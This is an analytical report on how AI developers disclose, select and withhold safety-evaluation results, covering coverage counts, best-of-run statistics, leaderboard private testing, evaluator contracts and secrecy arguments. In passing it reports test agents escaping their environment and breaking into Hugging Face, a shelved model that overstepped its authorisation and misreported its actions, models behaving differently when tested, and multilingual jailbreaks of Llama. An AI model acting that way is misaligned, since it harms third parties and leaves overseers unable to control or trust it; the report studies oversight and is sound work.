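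*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel and others, 2025) comes closest to measuring a trend in reporting. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations published after release, covering subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Developers' reporting was sparse and had declined over time in some areas, including bias and environmental impact. Third parties covered bias and harmful content more widely and rigorously than developers did.

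This suggests that looking only at developers' documents would exaggerate any decline in what the public can learn about bias, because outsiders fill some of the gap. They can't fill all of it, since an academic with ordinary access can test a chatbot for bias but can't measure the energy used to train it. The study's subject is also broader than safety evaluation as most frontier developers use the term. If a developer spent less of its report on bias and more on biological weapons, the study would record the decline in reporting on bias but wouldn't measure the added reporting on weapons.

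The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assesses companies instead of counting their documents. It concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and that the rest of the industry was far behind on basic transparency. Such an assessment can pick up weaknesses that a yes-or-no count misses, such as a company leaving out details of how it ran its tests. But it depends more on judgement, and its overall rating covers governance and long-term strategy as well as published results.

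Such comparisons also go out of date quickly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 8 November 2025. By the time it published the index, four of the eight companies in the comparison had released new models whose safety documents were not part of the evidence: Google DeepMind (Gemini 3 Pro), xAI (Grok 4.1), OpenAI (GPT-5.1) and Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.5).

### Whether coverage has risen or fallen

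| Count | Unit | Period | Result | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Model release by nine Chinese developers | 2021 to 15 September 2026 | 31 of 857 (3.6%); 9 (1.1%) by launch | Unclear: one figure for the whole period |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Company, judged on its flagship model | 2023, 2024 and 2025 | Average scores of 37, 58 and 40 | Up, then down, mostly on subjects other than safety tests |
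| AI Agent Index | Agent at a frontier level of autonomy | 2025 edition | 4 of 13 (31%) | Unclear: one edition |
| *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* | Developer report or outside evaluation | Up to 2025 | 186 developer reports and 183 outside sources | Down for developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact |
| AI Safety Index | Company | Evidence to 8 November 2025 | A judgement, not a share | Unclear: no count of results |

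None of these measures shows that coverage of dangerous-capability results has risen or fallen across the industry. The best evidence of a fall concerns developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact. The Chinese figures are weak evidence of a rise, because reasoning models are recent and a larger share of them have published results. But reasoning models also include many of the developers' most important models, which might have been better documented in any year.

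A yearly version of the SemiAnalysis count would help, but the share of models covered could be misleading on its own. Suppose a group of developers releases ten models one year and publishes safety results for two, then releases 100 the next year and publishes results for ten. The number of models with results rises fivefold, while the share falls from 20% to 10%. The public might be better informed than before if most of the extra releases were small variants of the same few models, but it would be worse informed if they were 90 separate models in wide use. Anyone measuring the trend should therefore publish both the number and the share of models covered, with separate figures for flagships and other models.

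## Selective reporting of the evaluations that were run

Selective reporting means publishing some results and not others depending on what they show. A developer can do this in at least four ways: by choosing which tests to report, which version of the model to report on, which run or setting to take the score from, and how much detail to give. A coverage count can't show whether a developer ran other tests, or ran the same test several times, and published only the results it liked.

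Outsiders can often see that a developer made one of these choices, but they can rarely tell why. The reason matters because a choice made out of habit or to save time is not selective reporting.

### Which tests the developer reports

Z.ai published a cyber result for one flagship model, left cyber out for the next, and reported cyber results again for the one after. The first result was on CyberGym, which gives a model the source code of vulnerable software and a short description of the flaw, and checks whether it can write an input that triggers the flaw. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.1* gave that model a score of 68.7, up from 48.3 for GLM-5 and the highest in its table. For GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, Z.ai's summary in *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* gives only coding scores, and NVIDIA's benchmark list for the model covers reasoning, mathematics, coding and tool use. For GLM-5.3, according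 to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published scores on CyberGym and a second cyber test, ExploitBench.

The gap for GLM-5.2 is easy to see in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), because each chapter sets CAISI's findings beside whatever the developer had reported on the same subject. On three of the four subjects, Z.ai had reported nothing:

| Subject | Z.ai's results | CAISI's findings |
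|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | None | Probably the strongest open-weight model at its release; about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 |
| Resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions | None | No publicly available attack succeeded; automated attacks took longer to work than on other open-weight models, but less long than on closed US models |
| Safeguards against misuse | None | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of 10 exploit-building tasks; answered sensitive biology questions more often than US models and less often than other Chinese ones |

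Some of these findings would have made good advertising. A company that got a result like CAISI's on a hijacking test would have good reason to publish it, so Z.ai probably either didn't run one or didn't think its customers would care. The safeguards findings are less flattering, and the table doesn't show whether Z.ai hid such tests or never ran them.

Tencent has since run the missing CyberGym test. Its *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reports that Tencent's security system solved 84.8% of 1,507 tasks with GLM-5.2 and 84.0% with GLM-5.1. The omission therefore doesn't seem to have hidden a fall, but it may have hidden an unimpressive gain, since 0.8 points is about 12 tasks and the previous model had gained 20 points. However, Tencent's system raises scores so much (GLM-5.1 scored 68.7% with a different tool) that it could mask a real difference between the two models.

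CAISI could do all this without Z.ai's permission because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

Results also differ between independent tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks. That matches CAISI's result on exploit-building but seems much worse than CAISI's result on openly malicious requests. The most likely explanation is that the two groups gave the model different kinds of requests.

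### Why a missing result proves little

A test may be missing from a developer's report because the developer never ran it, the result was boring, the test was faulty or too easy, or the result was bad. Even when developers report very selectively, a bad result is a less likely reason for the omission than many readers would assume.

Suppose developers release 100 models and run a cyber test on 60 of them. The results are reassuring for 45 models and alarming for 15. The developers publish 36 of the reassuring results (80%) and 3 of the alarming ones (20%). That leaves 61 models with no published cyber result. Nobody tested 40 of them, 9 did well, and 12 did badly. A reader who assumed that developers had withheld an alarming result for each of the 61 would be wrong about 49 of them, or 80%.

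Although no single omission proves much, the published results as a whole would still be badly misleading. Only 3 of the 39 published results (8%) would be alarming, compared with 15 of the 60 tests that developers ran (25%). Measuring this distortion requires a list of the tests that developers ran, like the regulator's records that exposed selective publication of antidepressant trials.

If a developer reported a test for its last model and dropped it for the next without explanation, and outsiders then found that the score had got worse, the obvious explanation would be that the developer was hiding a bad result. GLM-5.2 meets the first two conditions but not the third. A developer can easily avoid this suspicion by explaining why it dropped a test, as OpenAI did with its two saturated prompt-injection tests.

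### Which version the results come from

Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests and may add filters around it. Testing the model before these mitigations measures what it could do for someone who got past them, while testing it afterwards measures whether they work. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research non-profit FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found that companies rarely evaluated both versions.

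*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), describes what six companies reported about their models with and without safeguards. OpenAI reported both kinds of results for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and gave no results for the versions with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Alibaba published basic results for Qwen-2.5 with safeguards, Meta made a one-sentence claim about Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1.

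To show why both halves matter, FAR.AI tested four models on their knowledge of chemistry relevant to weapons, and then on how often they complied when the same questions were rewritten as dangerous requests:

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

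GPT-4o and o1 had similar chemistry scores, but GPT-4o complied far more often, so the scores alone would make the two models look equally dangerous. Compliance rates alone would make o1 look like Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though o1 was much more capable and would be a bigger problem if someone stole it or broke its safeguards. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it used questions mild enough for the models to answer, and it calls the exercise a proof of concept.

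I doubt many of these gaps came from companies looking at both sets of results and hiding the worse one. Anthropic left out the same half for Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which looks like a settled practice. But this can be just as misleading for readers, because a company that always reports results with safeguards will look safer than one that always reports results without them.

CAISI avoided the problem in its GLM-5.2 work by using two set-ups for the American models. It measured capabilities with the models' surrounding filters switched off, and measured safeguards on the versions available to the public.

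### Which run or setting supplies the score

The Virology Capabilities Test asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer from several, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version in which they must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) makes this comparison and suggests that the first version may have been too easy to separate the models. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI wasn't ignoring existing advice. Still, anyone relying on OpenAI's report would have missed the improvement in virology.

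The number of attempts allowed can matter even more. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. The second score is more useful for judging danger because a real user can try again. Anthropic planned to allow ten attempts on such tasks but later allowed one.

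Some low scores are probably due to poor technique. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, where METR had got 0.51. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which is a fair point, but as Stein-Perlman complains, it didn't explain the difference. Test settings can also raise a developer's scores. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it.

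Even with identical settings, a developer can improve its score by running a test repeatedly and reporting the best run. Suppose an attack truly succeeds against a model 20% of the time, and each run of the test uses 200 prompts. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a run's score and the true rate, is:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or about 2.8 percentage points

If the developer does ten independent runs, some will come out above 20% and some below. On a bell curve, the lowest of ten values is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean, so the best-looking run should show about:

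20% − (1.54 × 2.83 points) ≈ 15.6%

The reported success rate is more than a fifth lower than the true one, even though the model is no safer. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of runs and for a larger test.

| Number of runs | Expected lowest score, 200 prompts per run | Expected lowest score, 2,000 prompts per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 19.0% |
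| 10 | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| 20 | 14.7% | 18.3% |

Most of the gain comes from the first few runs, so a developer wouldn't need many to get a flattering figure. Reporting a confidence interval with the score doesn't solve the problem. A 95% interval from a single run has about a 2.5% chance of falling entirely below the true rate, but across ten runs the chance that at least one interval does so is about 22%.

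The full effect requires a lot of randomness in each run. If the developer reused the same 200 prompts, and the attack always worked on 40 of them and never on the other 160, every run would score 20% and it wouldn't matter which one the developer reported. Real tests have some randomness, but less than the full effect requires.

Reporting the average of all ten runs would remove the bias and cut the standard error to 0.9 points, without any extra runs. If a tester has a good reason to choose the best of several options, it can choose on one set of data and report the score on another. CAISI did this in its hijacking tests. It used a development set to pick the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model and situation, then measured that attack's success on separate test cases. An attacker would also pick the best attack available, so choosing it makes the test more realistic.

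### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of choosing which scores to report involves a chatbot leaderboard. The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, so the case shows how selective reporting works but is not evidence that any developer has picked its safety results this way.

Chatbot Arena users enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied data from 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers had tested several versions privately and could publish only the best one's score. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private versions from Meta,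 which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 on the site's image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They saw no private models from academic laboratories.

The NeurIPS abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that one provider tested 27 private versions before making a single model public, which ranked second on the leaderboard.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and the team used two of those models for experiments. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions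 in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the size of the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the gain at around 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it said this gain would shrink towards zero as new users voted. It also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as LMArena's systems had room for, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

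LMArena is right that the difference between the identical copies could easily be due to chance, but a developer can still benefit from chance by publishing only its best score. The margins of error were roughly 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10, so a developer that submitted two identical models and published the better score would gain about 6 points on average. Singh's team wanted a ban on withdrawing scores after submission and a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. LMArena instead proposed to mark a score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel.

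LMArena had also replied on social media that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. The blogger Simon Willison found this disappointing, since a developer could still test dozens of models and release only the best, leaving the other scores unpublished.

LMArena's best argument, that fresh votes correct a lucky score, doesn't apply to a system card. If a developer published the luckiest of ten safety scores, no new data would arrive to correct it. Developers should still compare several versions and release the safest, and that version's score will partly reflect a real improvement. To correct for luck, the developer only needs to test that version again and publish the new result.

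### How much detail the developer gives

A developer can publish a result but leave out what readers need to interpret it. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated computer networks, but gave no scores. Stein-Perlman points out that Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, yet Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 had no dangerous cyber capabilities.

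Reed and colleagues checked for missing detail more systematically. They used STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, which all three had helped to write. It has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They assessed the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against it, choosing these partly because they were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. For most tests, two of the researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and all three settled the disagreements. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising them.

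Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of these were met in full. No report met the other seven. For example, none gave sample questions, fully described how the testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities, or stated concretely which results would have changed the company's conclusion. Individual tests met far fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

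The missing details can change what a result means. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

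Stein-Perlman draws a harsher conclusion from the same generation of reports. He argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported that their models performed well on dangerous tasks, declared the models safe enough, and mostly didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. For example, o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought the model was still below its danger threshold.

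No company replied in the comments on his post. One commenter partly defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can do well on them and still be much less useful in practice. The argument is reasonable, but the companies should make it themselves in their reports, so that readers can judge it. Stein-Perlman's complaint is narrower than his title suggests, because he doesn't claim that the models were dangerous, and he thinks DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest that they weren't.

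Less prominent models have much thinner documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75.2% had fields about safety. But these often gave only general warnings, such as that the model might produce harmful content, without describing the tests or the failures the developer had observed. The more popular models were no better documented than the rest. This is some evidence that developers don't reserve their best safety reporting for popular models, though every model in the sample was already popular.

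### Whether reports improved in 2026

Some leading developers' reports have filled gaps that critics found in 2025. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers both dangerous capabilities and resistance to attack. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the company published an outside firm's biology results, which showed much more progress than its own results did. Z.ai reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2 but reported two cyber tests for GLM-5.3, and it held back the newer model's weights during two weeks of safety evaluation with outside security partners.

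Readers such as thezvi still had to ask what score would have put Mythos 5.2 over Anthropic's biology threshold, and Reed's team couldn't find such a score stated in any of the 2025 reports. In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues found that results were reported too inconsistently across leaderboards, model cards and company blogs for readers to reliably tell what a report omits. Reed's team had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time, and the Astra card fits that. But nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for the main 2026 system cards, so the size of any improvement is unclear.

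More detailed reports would expose some forms of selection but not others. STREAM asks how many times the developer ran each test, so an honest answer would reveal if a score was the best of ten. It also asks for the exact version of the model and the safeguards in place. But none of its 28 criteria covers tests that the developer ran and left out of the report, so a report could meet them all while omitting the test with the worst result.

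## Withheld results and the arguments for withholding

A developer can leave results it dislikes from its own tests out of the system card without asking anyone. It has less control over tests that other people run, so it relies on contracts and its power to refuse access. Governments also decide not to publish some results.

### Who controls an outside evaluator's report

Researchers who sign no agreement with a developer can publish what they like, but the developer can still stop them from testing. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief, reports that none of the seven large developers reviewed fully protected independent testing. Leading companies' terms of service prohibited it, so someone who tried to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini could lose their account or face legal action. The brief calls for a "safe harbor" to protect people who test in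 good faith. Companies may have changed their terms since early 2025.

Evaluators under contract see more but give up some control over what they publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the private talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

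Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply contradicts much of what the sources said. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve new firms' reports, and a company that can redact anything confidential has a lot of control if it also decides what is confidential. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

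Several agreements had become public by December. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need approval to publish. Those in the upper two don't, but Anthropic can redact their reports and they can challenge the redactions publicly. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four evaluators. Two of them have described their terms in some detail. Apollo Research did so in a thread quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and the non-profit laboratory Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

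| Evaluator | Developer | Right to publish | What the developer can cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto over findings | Narrowly defined material; METR can question the cuts in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anything, since it can refuse approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Two planned reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
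| Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control | Intellectual property and other non-public information; all results on internal-only models |

Apollo also cannot freely publish what it hears from staff. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been failing for months, Apollo could publish this only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. But if OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the agreement.

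Another of the four, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz points out that this work is closer to consulting than to auditing, and I expect much of it to stay private.

Evaluators also can't publish information they can't access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The company replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

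### The Hugging Face and Anthropic reports

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another safety non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated. According to Reuters, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

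OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. After reading OpenAI's comments, METR and Redwood also edited the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

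That admission bothers me more than the redactions. Readers can allow for a redaction if the report marks it, but they can't tell when an evaluator softened a sentence, or left it out, because it wanted to be invited back. Better contracts wouldn't entirely fix this as long as developers choose their evaluators. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

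METR's later work at Anthropic involved much heavier redaction. METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, then submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

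The public version still has the main findings. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. It also includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR says the public must rely on its judgement "more than we consider ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A count of disclosed results would not show this problem, because the report names the company's models and gives a figure.

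The same access let METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, along with other internal data. METR concluded that the public version understated how much research was accelerating. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But it thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, something readers of the public version alone could not have worked out.

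### Results that governments hold

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not published a study that would have embarrassed several companies. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in an exercise that NIST ran with Humane Intelligence. The targets included Meta's Llama, a Synthesia product that generates video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that the researchers found 139 new ways to get past the systems' safeguards. Llama, for example, gave information about joining terrorist groups when the researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

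NIST had completed a report but not published it when the magazine WIRED ran a story about it in 2025. The reasons are uncertain because they come from unnamed people who spoke to WIRED. Several said officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion, and another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

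The best reason to withhold a report listing 139 working attacks would have been that it would help attackers, but that is not among these explanations. Company representatives attended the exercise, so at least some of the developers could have fixed the problems, while users of their products learned about the problems from a leak.

The White House has a newer and even more secretive testing programme. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished the testing framework by early August. It was still confidential in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders didn't know what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the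 results or say who took part, so if a company says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it declined the test, passed it or failed it. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

The UK AI Security Institute depends on developers, and apparently now also on the US government, for early access to models. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and OpenAI's system card covers some of the institute's work. But ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, the first Anthropic model it had missed. Later in September, according to Politico's sources, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them.

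The institute's disclosure rate should account for these gaps. It has no pre-release result for Mythos 5.1 to withhold, so dividing its reports by the number of major releases would make it look more secretive than it is.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and other unreleased models

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, it told the public roughly what was wrong. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also quotes her on a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models.

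As CBS News reports it, the statement omits the test scores, the names of the tests and the standard the model had to meet. Readers can't tell whether the model overstepped its authority in one task in ten or one in ten thousand, or how it compared with GPT-6 Astra, which customers were already using. The figures would also interest other developers, who will probably run into the same problem if training a model to be more persistent makes it overstep more often.

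OpenAI deserves some credit for saying why it cancelled the release, since it could have announced a delay with a vague explanation. But its statement gives only the overall conclusion from the tests, so it doesn't count as a disclosed result.

Developers can publish results on unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August risk report gives an internal model called Model 2 a score of 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. METR's findings on research acceleration also concern unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. These results mostly show what the models can do, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic would publish the scores of a model that had failed a safety test.

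Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only on released ones, though its full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If a developer keeps a model internal because it did badly in testing, a clause like this also prevents publication of the bad result. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents did their damage during testing, which makes it hard to accept what would be the usual defence of such a clause, that a model without customers can't harm customers.

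### Would publication help attackers?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything about the company's safety work. The first is that some of it could be useful to malicious people. This justifies withholding a test result only if the report contains something attackers don't already know, helps them more than it helps the people trying to stop them, and can't be published with the dangerous part removed.

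The last premise is usually false. A biology report can give the model's score and omit the laboratory steps. Knowing that researchers found 139 ways past several products' safeguards doesn't enable anyone to attack Llama, though having the prompts would. The finding about four languages is a harder case, because the result itself is a hint that attackers could use.

Criminals can use even a bare score to choose a model. But if a model is already on sale, they can find out how often it refuses by asking it a few dozen questions, so withholding the score mainly keeps it from people who are less motivated to check. If the model is unreleased, though, a high score might encourage someone to steal it.

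How long the secrecy should last depends on the problem. A fixable flaw needs to stay secret only long enough for the developer to fix it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication. A delay protects less with open-weight models, because a fix doesn't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Instructions for making a dangerous virus will be just as dangerous in ten years. The argument therefore supports permanent secrecy for a few details, a delay for fixable flaws, and very little secrecy for scores.

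### Would rivals learn trade secrets?

Anthropic's other reason is that some information, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. This reason holds only if an evaluation report would show rivals something useful about how a company builds its models, and if protecting that matters more than letting the public check the findings. McCandlish added a safety argument when he defended the METR redactions. He said that showing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research would give other developers a "roadmap" and worsen the risks METR was worried about.

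I find this argument fairly convincing for training methods. If METR had published a list of the techniques that worked best, rival companies would have been very interested in it. The argument is less convincing for overall results, and Anthropic did let METR publish the 1.9 figure.

The best evidence of danger may also be a trade secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. A developer that settles those arguments itself has a conflict of interest. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic hid bad news from investors, but readers can't check. They have to trust METR to complain if it did, so METR's right to say whether its findings depended on redacted information is very important.

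Most trade secrets of this kind also go out of date. A rival would learn much more from Anthropic's October 2026 training methods in November 2026 than in 2029, when it would probably have found something better. This justifies a partial redaction that expires, perhaps after two years, but a permanent one needs a better reason. The company could get an extension if it can explain to the evaluator why the information is still valuable.

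### Would published tests stop working?

If test questions appear online, they can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well because they have memorized the answers. A developer can also train its models for a test it knows about. In either case, the score no longer measures what it used to, and somebody has to pay for a new test.

But this is a reason to hide the questions, not the results, because publishing a model's score on a virology test doesn't teach later models any virology.

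The risk that a model will recognise a test may justify withholding some of the method. Apollo Research found in earlier work with OpenAI that models behave differently when they realise they are being tested. A model trained on detailed descriptions of a test might recognise it more easily. A tester worried about this can publish the score, the number of runs and a general account of the set-up, but withhold the exact scenario.

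A developer can publish a test's questions once it has retired the test. Releasing the questions from OpenAI's two retired prompt-injection tests would do little harm, although the company would need to check that the attacks no longer work on older products. For a test still in use, a developer can write a few extra questions to publish as samples and never score a model on them.

### Would developers stop testing or refuse access?

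The fourth argument is that a developer that had to publish everything might run fewer tests or let fewer outsiders test its models. Much safety testing is voluntary, and a bad published result can drive customers away. This justifies secrecy only if the lost tests would be worth more than the extra published results.

Suppose developers run 100 tests a year and publish 30. A new rule makes them publish everything, and they cut back to 40 tests. The public sees ten more results, but the developers have 60 fewer. They might release a dangerous model because they never ran a test that would have revealed the danger. On these invented numbers, I would rather keep the secrecy. If testing fell only to 90, I would prefer the rule, because it would triple the number of published results with the loss of only ten tests.

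The effect would probably be closer to the second case for tests that a developer needs for its own decisions. OpenAI has to know whether its agents follow instructions, regardless of what it must publish, because customers won't keep paying for agents that don't. A rule could also require publication when a model is released instead of when a test is run. If every flagship model needed a published cyber test result, a developer couldn't avoid publishing by skipping the test.

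The worry about outside access is more serious, because a developer can give up outside evaluators much more easily than it can give up testing. METR and Redwood clearly took this worry seriously when they edited the Hugging Face report. But Anthropic gives its widest access to METR, whose findings it cannot veto, and narrower access to SecureBio, which needs permission to publish. If publishing rights simply scared developers off, one would expect the reverse. Presumably this is partly because Anthropic has worked with METR for longer and trusts it more, so an evaluator it doesn't know might not get the same terms.

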